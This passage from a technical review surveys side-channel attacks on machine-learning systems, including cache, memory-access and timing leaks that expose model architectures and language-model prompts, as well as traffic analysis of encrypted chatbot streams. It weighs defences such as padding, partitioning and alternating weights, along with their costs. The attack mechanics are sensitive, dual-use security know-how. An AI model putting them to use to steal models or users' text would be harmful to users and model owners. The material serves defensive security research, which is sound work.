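A metal shield weakens the fields that escape from the device. If it reduces the signal to a tenth and most of the noise comes from the attacker's own equipment, the attack needs about 100 times as many traces. A shield could be particularly useful against distant attacks, such as the one *Kraken* demonstrated through glass. It helps less against someone with physical access to the device, who can remove the shield or measure the supply current instead.

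### Alternating weights on the Edge TPU

All the defences so far in this section require new hardware or a reconfigurable chip. Kurian and colleagues wanted to protect Google's Edge TPU as sold. Its compiler accepts only a fixed set of operations, and the chip cannot run if/else instructions, which rules out most software defences. They trained several versions of each layer's weights and had the device pick one version of each layer at random for every inference. A network with two layers and two versions of each has four possible combinations.

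All combinations have to work. For each small batch of training data, the training program therefore picks one version of every layer at random, measures the error of that combination and updates only those versions. A second term in the training objective pushes the versions of a layer apart. (As printed, the formula would reward similar versions, so it probably contains a sign error.)

Choosing a version without if/else instructions takes some extra arithmetic. With three versions X, Y and Z, the device receives a list such as 0, 1, 0 and calculates 0 × X + 1 × Y + 0 × Z, which leaves only Y. The compiler requires convolution weights to stay fixed, so for those layers the chip runs all the versions in a random order, multiplies the unwanted outputs by zero and adds up the results.

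The random choice makes the signal vary more from run to run. The difference between the average signals of the fixed-input and random-input groups stays about the same, but the larger variation lowers the leakage score. Kurian and colleagues derive the limit

t ≤ K / √(A × (V − 1)/V × d² + B)

where t is the score, V is the number of versions and d is the distance between the two most similar versions, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences between their weights. K is the difference between the group averages, A describes how strongly the distance between versions affects the signal, and B covers all other variation. Both A and B shrink in proportion as the number of traces grows. The attacker can therefore overcome the added variation by averaging, just as with a noise generator.

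Two measurements are enough to calibrate the formula for a given device. In the second layer of a small digit classifier, the score was 312 without the defence and 101 with two versions. From these values, the formula predicts the following limits:

| Change from two versions | Predicted limit on the score |
|---|---|
| Eight versions, same distance | 78 |
| Unlimited versions, same distance | 73 |
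| Two versions, twice the distance | 53 |

Moving the versions further apart therefore helps much more than adding versions. Kurian and colleagues describe their results as a quadratic gain in security for a linear increase in cost, but the gain is quadratic in the distance between versions, while the cost is linear in the number of versions. In their experiments, adding versions to this layer reduced the distance between the closest pair, which offset part of the benefit.

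### What the Edge TPU defence costs

The table shows four of the configurations. Times and sizes are multiples of the unprotected network's.

| Network | Versions | Change in accuracy | Training time | Inference time | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | 2 | +0.6 points | 1.85 | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Digit classifier | 8 | −0.5 points | 30.10 | 5.14 | 4.33 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 2 | −0.5 points | 2.39 | 2.58 | 2.06 |
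| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | −0.3 points | 2.7 | 3.17 | 1.04 |

Across all the tests, inference took 2.58 to 5.57 times as long, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. The slowest configuration was the digit classifier with six versions.

EfficientNet took 62.0 milliseconds instead of 19.5, although only its first two layers had extra versions. Running the entire original network three times would take only 58.6 milliseconds, so some of the increase must come from selecting versions and moving data, not just from the repeated convolutions. Similarly, the digit classifier slowed sharply when it went from one version to two, but only slightly more with three or four. Kurian and colleagues expect a lower overhead on chips that support if/else instructions, because such chips could run only the chosen version.

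### How much the scores improve

By the square-root rule, squaring the ratio of the scores shows how many times more traces it takes to detect the leak:

| Network and layer | Score without defence | Score with defence | Increase in traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, layer 1 | 155 | 152 | 1.04 times |
| Digit classifier, layer 2 | 312 | 101 | 9.5 times |
| CIFAR-10, convolution 1 | 207 | 186 | 1.2 times |
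| CIFAR-10, convolution 2 | 542 | 280 | 3.7 times |
| CIFAR-10, convolution 3 | 461 | 184 | 6.3 times |
| CIFAR-10, convolution 4 | 318 | 178 | 3.2 times |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected layers | 272 | 20 | 185 times |
| EfficientNet, convolution 1 | 511 | 146 | 12 times |
| EfficientNet, convolution 2 | 285 | 146 | 3.8 times |
| EfficientNet, convolution 3 | 316 | 73 | 19 times |
| EfficientNet, convolution 4 | 313 | 73 | 18 times |
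| EfficientNet, convolution 5 | 285 | 132 | 4.7 times |

The digit classifier's scores come from 100,000 traces and the others from 20,000, so the scores themselves cannot be compared between networks. EfficientNet's third to fifth convolutions improved without extra versions of their own because the values they receive from the first two layers now vary between runs.

In absolute terms, these leaks are still easy to detect. For the second layer of the digit classifier, reaching the threshold of 4.5 takes about 199 traces instead of about 21. At the measured speeds, an attacker needs 1.5 seconds of inference instead of 0.05, while the running time for every user is 3.43 times as long. The two protected layers of EfficientNet each reach the threshold after about 19 traces.

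The first layers of the two smaller networks barely improved. Kurian and colleagues attribute this to leakage from the raw input, which changing the weights cannot remove. A high score caused by input leakage does not show whether the weights are exposed, as with the pixel leak in Dubey and colleagues' masked design. Input leakage also does not explain why EfficientNet's first layer improved so much.

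The best result came from a digit classifier with eight versions and a much stronger push to keep them apart. Most points in its second layer scored below 4.5, with a peak slightly above, and the first layer peaked at 42. But this test used only 20,000 traces, which lowers every score. With the same number of traces, the unprotected second layer would have scored about 140 and the first about 69. The defence therefore raised the number of traces needed by a factor of almost 1,000 in the second layer, to just under 20,000, but by a factor of less than three in the first.

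That is a large gain for the second layer, though masked designs have passed with 2 million traces. Kurian and colleagues report that accuracy changed by less than 1% in this setting but do not list the overhead. Eight versions with the weights pushed less far apart took 5.14 times as long as the unprotected network, and pushing the weights further apart should not change the running time much.

All these results come from leakage tests, not from attempts to recover weights. According to the researchers' derivation, the average signal corresponds roughly to the average of the weight versions, so an attacker might recover the averaged weights. The experiments do not show how well a network with those weights would work.

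The selection step could be a more serious weakness. Multiplying a whole set of weights or outputs by zero probably looks different in a trace from multiplying it by one. If an attacker can see that difference, they can sort the traces by version and attack each version as a set of fixed weights. With two versions, that would take only about twice as many traces as an attack on the unprotected network.

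## What stops cache and memory-access attacks, and at what cost?

Some attackers run a program on the victim's processor and time that program's own memory accesses. Stopping them requires changing which memory the victim's program uses or what the two programs share. Noise generators, balanced circuits and shields don't stop these attackers because those defenses change only what a probe or a voltage sensor records.

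### From memory accesses to layer sizes

A processor moves data between memory and cache in blocks called lines, usually of 64 bytes. Each address maps to one small group of cache slots, called a set, so lines that map to the same set can displace one another. On a typical desktop processor, each core has its own first-level (L1) cache of about 32 kilobytes, and all the cores share a last-level cache of several megabytes. An attacker can watch the last-level cache from any core. To watch the L1 cache, the attacker must run on the victim's core at the same time, which is possible with hyper-threading, a feature that lets two programs share a core.

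Flush+Reload, which needs shared memory, detects that the victim used a particular cache line. Prime+Probe works without shared memory, but it is noisier and detects only that the victim used some line in a cache set. Neither method reads the data itself.

*Cache Telepathy*, by Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, worked out layer sizes from such observations. Software usually computes a convolution as one large matrix multiplication. The first matrix has one row per kernel, and the second has one column for each place the kernel is applied to the input. Their shared dimension is the number of input channels (the separate maps of values that the previous layer produced) times the number of positions in the kernel. If the attacker finds that this dimension is 576 and the previous layer has 64 channels, the kernel has 576 / 64 = 9 positions, so it measures 3 × 3.

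The attacker finds the dimensions of a matrix by counting blocks. Mathematics libraries such as OpenBLAS and Intel's MKL split large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache, and in OpenBLAS two short functions copy the blocks into place. The attacker checks every 2,000 clock cycles whether the victim has run either function. Multiplying the number of calls by the block size, which is public or easy to work out, gives the size of the matrix.

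The researchers assumed that the attacker already knows the number and types of layers. They allowed 32 possible numbers of kernels and 11 kernel widths, or 352 combinations per convolutional layer. They counted five distinct layers in VGG-16, an image classifier, which gives 352⁵, or about 5.4 trillion, candidates. Their attack on OpenBLAS left 16, reducing the attacker's uncertainty from about 42 bits to 4. They estimated that training all 16 to see which works best would cost about $2,000. For ResNet-50, a deeper classifier with shortcuts between layers, 512 candidates remained, and they estimated the training cost at about $74,000.

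Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018), in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, monitored calls to functions in TensorFlow instead of the matrix library. This reveals the number and order of layers but not their sizes. It also works when a GPU does the arithmetic, because the CPU still calls the functions. They could not recover weights or inputs, because the matrix code uses the same memory whatever numbers it multiplies.

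Compilers such as TVM and Glow turn a network into a standalone program with its own matrix code, so an attacker has no shared library code to flush. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues) attacked such programs with Prime+Probe. The compilers arrange each layer's loops to make good use of the cache, so layers of different types and sizes use it in recognizably different patterns.

DeepCache trained its attack on layers from common image classifiers, excluding its two targets, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. It compiled each target with both compilers and monitored 64 sets of the last-level cache. For three of the four resulting programs, the attack identified every layer's type and settings. For ResNet-18 compiled with TVM, it identified 95.2% of the types and 92.6% of the settings correctly. The attack also reduced the number of possible ways to connect the layers from more than 10 million to 16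 for VGG-16 and 80 for ResNet-18. It does not recover weights, but it shows how the program arranges them in memory, which could help another attack.

### Text from language models

Cache attacks on language models also expose the user's text. These models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a table with one row of numbers per token. The program looks up a token's row whenever it feeds that token into the model, so an attacker who sees which row entered the cache knows the token.

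Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, attacked models that run on personal computers. The software often maps the model file directly into memory, and another program that opens the file shares that copy, which makes Flush+Reload possible. Each answer token goes back into the model to produce the next one, so the attack covers answers as well as prompts. The spy program never has to send a query. The tokens of a prompt enter the model together, which scrambles their order, so the researchers trained a second language model to put them back in order.

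Across five models, the recovered answers matched the originals at 94.8% on a character-by-character measure, and the recovered prompts at 82.7%. For prompts of about 200 tokens, the match was only about a third. Judging by similarity of meaning, Gao and colleagues counted 99.9% of prompts as leaked, but that measure is lenient. In a separate test, they guessed prompts from the recovered answers alone, and 95.8% of the guesses still counted as successes. Adding cache data on the prompts raised the character match from 55.2% to 76.2%.

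In *Spill The Beans*, Adiletta and Sunar (2025) flushed and reloaded rows of the same kind of table. According to their abstract, reprinted by Semiconductor Engineering (2025), they recovered 80–90% of a random API key (a password for programs) and 40% of English text by watching a single run.

Both attacks require the table to be in memory that the attacker can share. *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by attacking a later step, when the processor looks up the text for each token the model has produced. The attack uses Flush+Reload on the library's code, which programs share by default, to detect when a lookup happens, and Prime+Probe on the L1 cache to find roughly which part of the table was read. This location is too imprecise to distinguish many tokens, so a language model fills in the most plausible text.

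In general chat, the attack succeeded for 57% to 87% of full answers and 26% to 62% of opening segments, depending on the model, machine and software. Under realistic conditions, it succeeded for 30% of opening segments on OpenClaw, a popular agent program. The standard for success was generous, since one reconstruction counted even though it had replaced fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome with cyanobacteria and fungi.

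### What encryption leaves visible

Encrypting the model does not prevent attacks that use only memory addresses. Neural network accelerators usually keep weights and intermediate results in separate memory chips, and an attacker with physical access can probe the connection. Lee and colleagues note that such a probe picks up each transfer's data, its address, and whether it is a read or a write. Encryption scrambles the data but leaves the addresses readable, because the memory chip needs them to find the data.

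Hua and colleagues showed in 2018 that memory access patterns are enough to attack a convolutional network. Mohammadi and colleagues report using these patterns to work out both the architecture and the parameters of encrypted models.

The sizes of layers follow from a simple regularity. An accelerator writes a layer's results to memory and reads them back as the next layer's input, while it only ever reads the weights. Suppose the attacker sees the chip read 100,352 bytes that it wrote earlier and 18,432 bytes that it never writes, and then write 200,704 new bytes. These are the layer's input, weights and output. If each value takes one byte and the picture stays the same size, then

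input = S² × C₁

output = S² × C₂

weights = R² × C₁ × C₂

where S is the width of the picture, R the width of the kernel, and C₁ and C₂ the numbers of input and output channels. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives S⁴/R², so S²/R is 3,136/3. Among kernels up to 11 wide, only R = 3 gives a whole number for S, which is 56. The layer therefore has 32 input channels and 64 output channels.

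Weights are harder to get from memory addresses, but some accelerators reduce memory traffic by storing only the non-zero results. The number of bytes written then shows how many results ReLU set to zero, which depends on the weights. An attacker who can choose the inputs can use this count to narrow the weights down.

Trusted execution environments also leave cache and memory-access attacks possible. They keep a program's memory encrypted and inaccessible to the operating system or cloud operator, but the program still shares caches and memory controllers with the rest of the machine. A malicious operator is better placed than an ordinary program to observe this shared hardware, because the operator controls scheduling and memory management. Manufacturers often exclude side channels from the protection they promise.

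The ciphertext can also leak information. If the encryption always turns the same value at the same address into the same ciphertext, an observer can tell when a value repeats. *SparSEEty* (2026), which describes an attack that extracts tokens from language-model services, cites an earlier attack, HyperTheft, that used ciphertext to steal weights from trusted execution environments.

Lee and colleagues explain that attackers cannot probe the connection between the memory and the processor when both sit in the same package, as in many recent GPUs. This does not affect attacks through the cache.

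### What the defences cost

Few researchers have measured these defences on neural networks. The table keeps those measurements apart from figures for other workloads.

| Defence | Measured on neural networks | Other published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Private copy of the model file | Loading 17% slower; nearly 32% more memory with two or more copies running (Gao and colleagues) | – |
| No hyper-threading | – | 25–35% lower performance (cited by Weiss and colleagues) |
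| Cache partitioning | – | Depends on the program and its share of the cache |
| Cache randomization | – | About 1–2% slower in the designers' simulations |
| Decoy networks | 33–47% more time (Hong and colleagues) | – |
| Extra layers and random paths | 34% more time (Hong and colleagues) | – |
| Oblivious memory | At least six times as many cache accesses, simulated (Liu and colleagues) | – |

The attack papers from 2024 to 2026 recommend partitioning or randomization but don't report how much either slows inference. None of them measures the overhead of runtime detection.

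### Sharing less

The defence against Flush+Reload with the least overhead is to give each program its own copy of the model file. The 17% overhead applies only to loading the model, not to each answer, so it matters little for a program that runs all day. The extra memory is a bigger problem on a personal computer, but only if several copies run at once. The operating system can undo this protection through deduplication, which merges identical pages in memory. Most cloud providers turn deduplication off for this reason. Gao and colleagues would prefer to let only approved programs share the file, but they did not build or measure this.

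Another option is to keep the token table on the GPU. Gao and colleagues attacked ten programs at their default settings and failed only against the GPU version of HuggingFace Transformers, which looks up tokens on the GPU. Nine of the ten programs looked up tokens on the CPU, even when a GPU did the rest. Weiss and colleagues write that GPU lookup is common whenever a model fits in GPU memory, but these results suggest otherwise.

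*Cache Telepathy* allows a rough estimate of what an end to sharing is worth, because it tested the same networks with Flush+Reload and with Prime+Probe:

| Network and library | Candidates left, shared memory | Candidates left, no shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, OpenBLAS | 16 | 16 |
| VGG-16, MKL | 64 | 1,936 |
| ResNet-50, OpenBLAS | 512 | 512 |
| ResNet-50, MKL | 6,144 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Removing the shared memory would not have helped the owner with OpenBLAS. With MKL, it would have made the search for ResNet-50 infeasible, mostly because MKL handles small matrices with a special method that Prime+Probe cannot track. This protection is unreliable, since DeepCache got good results from Prime+Probe by interpreting the traces better.

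Turning off hyper-threading stops attacks on the L1 cache, including the one by Weiss and colleagues, but not attacks on the last-level cache. The performance loss may be smaller than the quoted 25–35% for a language model that runs mainly on a GPU, because the CPU does less of the work.

### Partitioned caches

Cache partitioning gives programs separate parts of the cache but still lets them share memory. Intel's Cache Allocation Technology (CAT) reserves some of the places in every set of the last-level cache for one program. The attacker and victim then cannot push out each other's data, so Prime+Probe has nothing to measure. An operating system can get a similar effect by page colouring, choosing memory pages so that two programs' data map to different sets.

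CAT probably does not stop Flush+Reload, although Gao and colleagues expect it to. CAT limits where a program can place new lines in the cache, but the program can still read lines from anywhere in it. If the victim loads a shared line, the attacker's next access to that line is still fast. CAT also leaves the L1 cache unprotected, and it is usually missing from the consumer processors on which people run local models.

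Yan and colleagues predicted a "moderate" slowdown from partitioning and similar defences but did not measure it. Results for ordinary programs are a poor guide, because the slowdown for neural networks could be larger or smaller. Matrix libraries choose block sizes to fill the cache, so a smaller share of it could slow them considerably until someone retunes them. But a large language model may slow down very little, because it reads billions of weights for each token and can keep hardly any of them in the cache.

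### Randomized caches

A Prime+Probe attacker needs to know which addresses compete for the same cache set, and cache randomization makes that hard to find out. Three designs show how the technique developed.

CEASER encrypts each address before using it to choose a cache set and gradually changes the key, so any group of competing addresses an attacker has found soon stops working. The defence holds only if finding a new group takes longer than changing the key. Within a year, its own designer had published faster search methods that broke the original version. CEASER does not stop Flush+Reload, because the attacker flushes a shared address directly and does not need to know its set.

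ScatterCache maps addresses differently for each place in a cache set, so two addresses that compete for one place rarely compete for the others. Attackers responded by collecting many addresses that each overlap with the target in a single place. This took far fewer memory accesses than the designers had estimated.

MIRAGE discards a random line from the whole cache whenever it needs room, so in normal operation no group of addresses competes for the same set. An attacker can still measure how much of the cache the victim fills. This reveals little about an encryption key but may reveal more about a neural network, because a large layer fills more of the cache than a small one and changes in the amount filled could show where layers begin.

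The designers' estimates of a 1–2% slowdown come from simulations of general processor benchmarks. Even if inference slowed down no more than this, a model's owner could use the defence only on a processor that has it built in. Weiss and colleagues note that consumer systems generally lack such mechanisms.

Software can randomize its own data instead. Weiss and colleagues suggest reshuffling the table that turns tokens into text, or regularly restarting the program, which also moves the table. The attacker first has to learn the table's layout by sending queries to the model, and a reshuffle makes that knowledge useless. But with 250 purpose-made queries over about six minutes, the attacker reached a success rate of more than 55%, close to the maximum of 57.5% for that configuration. The program would therefore have to reshuffle at least every few minutes. The same preparation took about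 three hours with ordinary-looking queries, so limiting unusual requests would delay the attack.

### Decoys

Hong and colleagues ran a tiny network alongside ResNet-50 as a decoy. Flush+Reload reveals that a function was called but not which program called it, so the attacker counts the decoy's layers together with the real ones. The decoy raised the total error in the attacker's counts of eight layer types and operations from 2.9, out of 173, to between 1,282 and 2,211. It also increased inference time from 17.9 seconds to between 23.8 and 26.3 seconds.

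The error count overstates the protection because it mostly reflects how active the decoy was. A decoy with only a convolutional layer made the attacker count 369 convolutions instead of 53, but the attacker still counted 47 ReLU layers instead of 49. ReLU layers had been one of the best clues for telling architectures apart. Adding ReLU to the decoy hid those layers, but the numbers of pooling and fully connected layers remained visible in every version.

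An attacker could also learn to recognize the decoy. It repeats the same few operations continuously, even when the real network is idle, so its pattern is easy to record on its own. An attack like Cache Telepathy, which measures matrix sizes, might tell tiny layers from large ones directly. Hong and colleagues tested neither approach, so the attacker's remaining uncertainty could be much smaller than the error count implies.

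Their second defence changes the network itself. It adds layers that preserve the dimensions of their input, and splits sections with shortcuts into several paths that the program chooses between at random. Changing 3 of the network's 16 blocks this way raised the error to about 28 and the time to 24.0 seconds. This defence takes as much time as the smallest decoy and causes far fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to filter out because the extra operations are a real part of the computation.

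### Oblivious and padded access

Oblivious memory hides which item a program is reading by always fetching other items with it. In the best-known scheme, Path ORAM, the items are stored in a tree, and each belongs to a randomly chosen path from the root to a leaf. To read one item, the program reads everything on its path and then assigns the item to a new random path. An observer sees only a series of random paths, even if the program reads the same item repeatedly.

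Liu and colleagues simulated Path ORAM for compiled networks, treating each cache set as an item. It stopped the DeepCache attack but required at least six times as many cache accesses. They did not measure running time. The overhead would also grow with the amount of memory to protect, because a larger tree has longer paths. Unlike partitioning, Path ORAM can also protect an external memory connection, because the addresses no longer reveal which data is being accessed.

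Liu and colleagues also suggest a lower-overhead defence, in which every part of the computation uses all the cache sets. Some code from the Glow compiler already does this by accident. Its inner loop reads two new lines on each pass and fills the whole L1 cache after 256 passes, so an attacker who checks later finds every set in use. But an attacker could still read the same programs completely through the last-level cache, which was 384 times as large on the test machine. A program would need far more extra accesses to cover that cache, and Liu and colleagues did not build this defence.

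Another possible defense is to hide the matrix sizes. Cache Telepathy cannot precisely measure a dimension that is no larger than one block, so shrinking the matrices helps a little, mainly in layers that are already small. Yan and colleagues rejected turning blocking off because the matrix code would then use the cache very poorly.

This kind of defence is easier to apply to language models, because the leak comes from looking up one row of a table. Mathematically, the lookup multiplies the whole table by a list of zeros with a single 1. Programs skip the zeros to save time, which causes the leak. The full multiplication would read every row for every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models Gao and colleagues attacked, the table holds about 525 million of the 8 billion parameters, so reading all of it would add roughly 7% to the data the model reads for each token of an answer. The delay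 would be proportionally longer if the main processor handled the table while a fast GPU did the rest.

The table that turns tokens back into text is much smaller, probably a few megabytes, and scanning all of it should take little time compared with generating a token. If these estimates are about right, constant access would add far less overhead than general oblivious memory and would not need new hardware. Gao, Weiss and their colleagues did not test this defence.

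### Runtime detection

Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe both cause many cache misses, so a detector can look for these attacks using the processor's built-in cache-miss counters. The operating system reads the counters at regular intervals and stops a program whose miss count exceeds a threshold.

Detecting attacks is harder with neural networks than with ciphers. A large model constantly reads weights that do not fit in the cache, so frequent cache misses are normal, and a threshold low enough to catch an attacker may also flag other users' models. The detector must also raise an alarm before the first inference ends, because Hong and colleagues reconstructed an architecture after watching just one. Detection is more useful against theft of text, where stopping the attacker early protects everything the user writes afterwards.

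Attackers can also avoid most of these misses by using a variant called Flush+Flush, which measures how long the flush instruction takes. That time depends on whether the line was in the cache. The attacker's program never reloads the line, so it causes almost no misses. Gao and colleagues expect their attack would work with this method too. Watching for suspicious queries would not help against their attack either, because their spy program sends none.

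## What reduces timing leaks and leaks on shared GPUs?

A timing attacker measures how long the victim's work takes, sometimes from another computer, whereas a cache attacker times their own memory accesses. A defence against timing attacks can make the work take the same time whatever the secret is, or change what the attacker observes, for example by delaying a reply. On a shared GPU, a defence can also keep the attacker's program away from the victim's.

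### Operations whose duration depends on the data

Lee and colleagues note that on some microcontrollers, the time for floating-point arithmetic and for ReLU varies with the data. ReLU usually starts out as a branch in the program that replaces a value with zero if it is negative. The two paths can take different numbers of clock cycles, so a layer's run time depends on how many of its sums are negative.

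A programmer can avoid the branch by using the sign bit. In four bits, −3 is 1101. Copying its top bit into every position gives 1111, and flipping all the bits gives 0000. ANDing this with 1101 gives 0000. For 5 (0101), the same steps give 0000, then 1111, then 0101, so 5 is unchanged. The processor runs the same few instructions either way. This is called constant-time code, and for ReLU it adds very little work.

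Other operations are harder to fix. Programs often look up sigmoid and tanh in a table, which can replace a timing leak with a cache leak. A processor without floating-point circuits has to align and round floating-point values in software, and the number of steps can depend on those values. Converting the network to fixed-point integers avoids this on processors that always multiply integers in the same number of cycles, but the extra rounding may lower accuracy.

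The fixed-cycle circuits in neural network chips avoid this problem, but they make an easy operation take as long as the hardest one. They protect the values but not the network's architecture.

### A leak in max pooling

Ordinary processors run library code that may contain branches the network's owner has never seen. Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation of User Privacy in Deep Neural Networks*, found such a branch in PyTorch, a widely used software library. Its max-pooling code scans a small window of values and overwrites the stored maximum whenever a value is larger. It writes four times for the values 1, 2, 3, 4 but only once for 4, 3, 2, 1. Pictures of different classes produce different numbers of writes, so their run times differ.

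In a small network for CIFAR-10, the median run times separated 43 of the 45 pairs of classes. A classifier trained on the run times identified the correct class 99.35% of the time. However, each guess used 100 different pictures of the same class, each timed 500 times inside the program itself, for a total of 50,000 inferences. The experiment shows that run times can reveal an input's class, but not that an attacker could classify one patient's scan by timing one reply.

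The repair writes a value at every step, whether or not the maximum has changed. The program puts the old maximum and the new value into a two-element array and uses the result of comparing them (0 or 1) as the index of the one to keep. The attack's accuracy fell to 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Run times in the two pooling layers still separated 25 and 16 pairs of classes, down from 45 and 44, but the remaining separation may be noise. The test counts a pair as separable if one class is slower in slightly more than half of the repetitions. With ten repetitions, about 15 pairs would meet this threshold by chance even if run time did not depend on the class.

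Shukla and colleagues say the repair adds little overhead but give no running times. For nine values in random order, the original code writes 2.8 times on average and the repaired code writes nine times. Pooling is usually a small part of an inference, and code without unpredictable branches often runs faster, so the overall slowdown may well be small. Meta, which developed PyTorch, acknowledged the report as a valid issue in 2022.

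### Giving up the speed of skipped zeros

Chips and programs that skip multiplications by zero have a larger leak, and removing it adds more overhead. ReLU produces many zeros, and their number depends on the input. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an attack that could use this dependence to predict the network's classification.

The sure way to prevent the timing leak from skipping zeros is to carry out every multiplication, but this loses all the speed gained by skipping. If a fraction z of the multiplications involve a zero and skipping takes no time, skipping makes a layer run 1/(1 − z) times as fast. Turning it off therefore doubles the run time if half of the multiplications can be skipped, and makes it five times as long if 80% can. Real hardware gains less from skipping because finding the non-zero values takes time, so turning it off slows the hardware less.

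Two compromises keep part of the speedup from skipping multiplications by zero. A designer can skip only zero weights, which are the same for every input. The run time then reveals roughly how many weights are zero but nothing about the user's data. Alternatively, the chip can wait at the end of each layer until a fixed time has passed. Suppose that between 40% and 55% of a layer's multiplications are non-zero, with an average of 47.5%. Always taking as long as the 55% case adds about 16% to the average time, whereas skipping nothing would more than double it. An input above the 55% limit would still take longer, and an attacker could detect the difference. The waiting also hides nothing from an attacker with a power probe, who can see when the chip stops computing.

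### What encrypted traffic reveals about a conversation

Language-model services usually send an answer as they produce it, one or a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the text but not its length, because it adds a constant amount to the length of each message. Anyone who can record the traffic, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's Wi-Fi, can see the size and arrival time of every packet, so a complete defence has to hide both.

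In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether this is enough to recognize a topic. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a perfect classifier and, by their account, 50% for random guessing. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models.

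The paper also projects that, for 17 models, an attacker could find 5–20% of the conversations on the topic without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. The test set is too small to support this. Even if the classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 4,000. At that rate, the attacker would get two or three false alarms for every conversation on the topic, and would catch the real one at most a fifth of the time. The attack is much more worrying when an observer already has reason to watch a particular person.

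McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences. The main results are for GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both easy to attack and hard to defend:

| Defence | Score without defence | Score with defence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding of each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | Extra bytes in every message |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in larger, later steps |
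| Injecting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | 2–3 times the traffic |

The effect of dummy packets varied by model. They lowered the score of an attack that used only packet sizes from 90.0% to 72.1% on Grok 3 mini, but did not weaken it on Gemini 1.5 Flash. In simulations, sending five or more tokens together removed most of the risk for most models. However, services that already grouped tokens were not reliably safe. Attacks still scored at least 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six.

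Cloudflare had already added random padding after an earlier attack, and OpenAI and Microsoft added it after hearing about *Whisper Leak*. McDonald and Bar Or believe padding makes today's attacks impractical. That is plausible if an observer is searching millions of conversations for a rare topic, but a score of 92.9% is still far better than guessing.

The traffic can also reveal which model is answering. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models that they ran themselves. A classifier using only packet sizes, directions and times identified the model with 97.7% accuracy. It also identified which of six kinds of prompt the user had sent, such as a coding task or a mathematics problem, with 76.7% accuracy, against 17% for guessing. The study used only ten prompts of each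 kind, so accuracy in identifying the kind of prompt may be lower for the more varied prompts people send in practice. When the researchers reworded the prompts, the classifier identified the model less often but still did much better than chance.

### Padding that stops too early

A provider's padding may not reach the user. In *NetEcho*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) examined seven common ways of offering a language model and found full padding and batching in only one, the large vendors' own chatbots. Many other companies build chatbots on a vendor's model, and their servers unpack the padded or grouped messages and send the tokens to the user one by one.

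The researchers attacked the other six arrangements with questions on ten medical and ten legal topics, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. Five of them show the pattern:

| Service | Existing defence | Medical topic identified | Legal topic identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own chatbot | None | 98.2% | 92.9% |
| DeepSeek's programming interface | One to three tokens per packet | 93.7% | 88.7% |
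| GPT-4o's programming interface | About two tokens per packet | 73.0% | 80.7% |
| Chatbot built on a GPT model | Grouping lost on the way to the user | 92.0% | 89.2% |
| Chatbot built on a self-hosted model | Padding lost on the way to the user | 91.6% | 89.6% |

Grouping tokens on GPT-4o's interface gave some protection, but the chatbot built on that interface lost most of it. Each application can fix this by padding its own traffic. Padding takes little extra bandwidth, but developers have to change the format in which their software sends messages, and popular toolkits do not support this.

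*NetEcho* also reconstructs the text of whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 95%, but they count any reconstruction that is at least 50% similar in meaning to the original as a success. Their attacker had collected thousands of examples from the same application, with prompts built to a common pattern, so a free-ranging conversation would be harder to recover.

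### Speculative decoding

Some services speed up their models with speculative decoding. A method that takes little compute, such as a smaller model, guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once. The service sends several tokens together when the guesses are right and only one when they are wrong. Predictable passages therefore travel in larger packets than surprising ones, and each answer leaves a characteristic pattern of packet sizes.

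Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used a chatbot's network packets to tell which of 50 medical questions a user had asked. On a server more than 1,500 miles away, packet sizes identified the question 77.6% of the time when the model gave fairly consistent answers, and 24% of the time at a setting that made the answers more random. Guessing would be right 2% of the time. The intervals between packets alone identified the question 14.4% of the time, and 6.4% when the researchers simulated a busy server. These results suggest that adding random delays would address the weaker of the two leaks.

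The attacker in these tests had recorded the exact questions beforehand. When users reworded them, the attacker's accuracy on three other speculation methods fell to between 18.8% and 40%.

Padding every message to 1,024 bytes reduced the attack to guessing. Wei and colleagues estimate that this takes 230 times the original data, but they count only the text itself, about 4.5 bytes per message. Real messages also carry formatting data, which *NetEcho* measured at 102 bytes per packet on DeepSeek's chatbot and 264 bytes per token on its programming interface. Including this, the traffic would grow roughly 5 to 11 times for single-token messages, and an answer sent in 500 packets would take up about 0.6 megabytes, less than many web pages. Fixed-size messages still reveal how many packets the answer took and when they arrived, so the remaining leak could be somewhat above the 2% that Wei and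 colleagues measured.

Adding up to 48 random bytes per message required sending only 5 to 8 times as much data as the original text. It reduced the attack's accuracy to near chance for two of the speculation methods, but the attack still succeeded 27% of the time on the third, which copies its guesses from a store of earlier conversations. Sending the output of 20 steps together adds no data, but the attack was still 52% accurate on the third method, and users would see their text arrive in bursts, with long pauses between them. Of the three defences, fixed padding protects best by far, and for ordinary text it adds a modest amount of data in absolute terms.

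### Prompt caches shared between users

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can answer. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a company's standing instructions, so servers keep the intermediate results for that text and reuse them for later prompts that begin the same way. The first token of the answer then arrives sooner.

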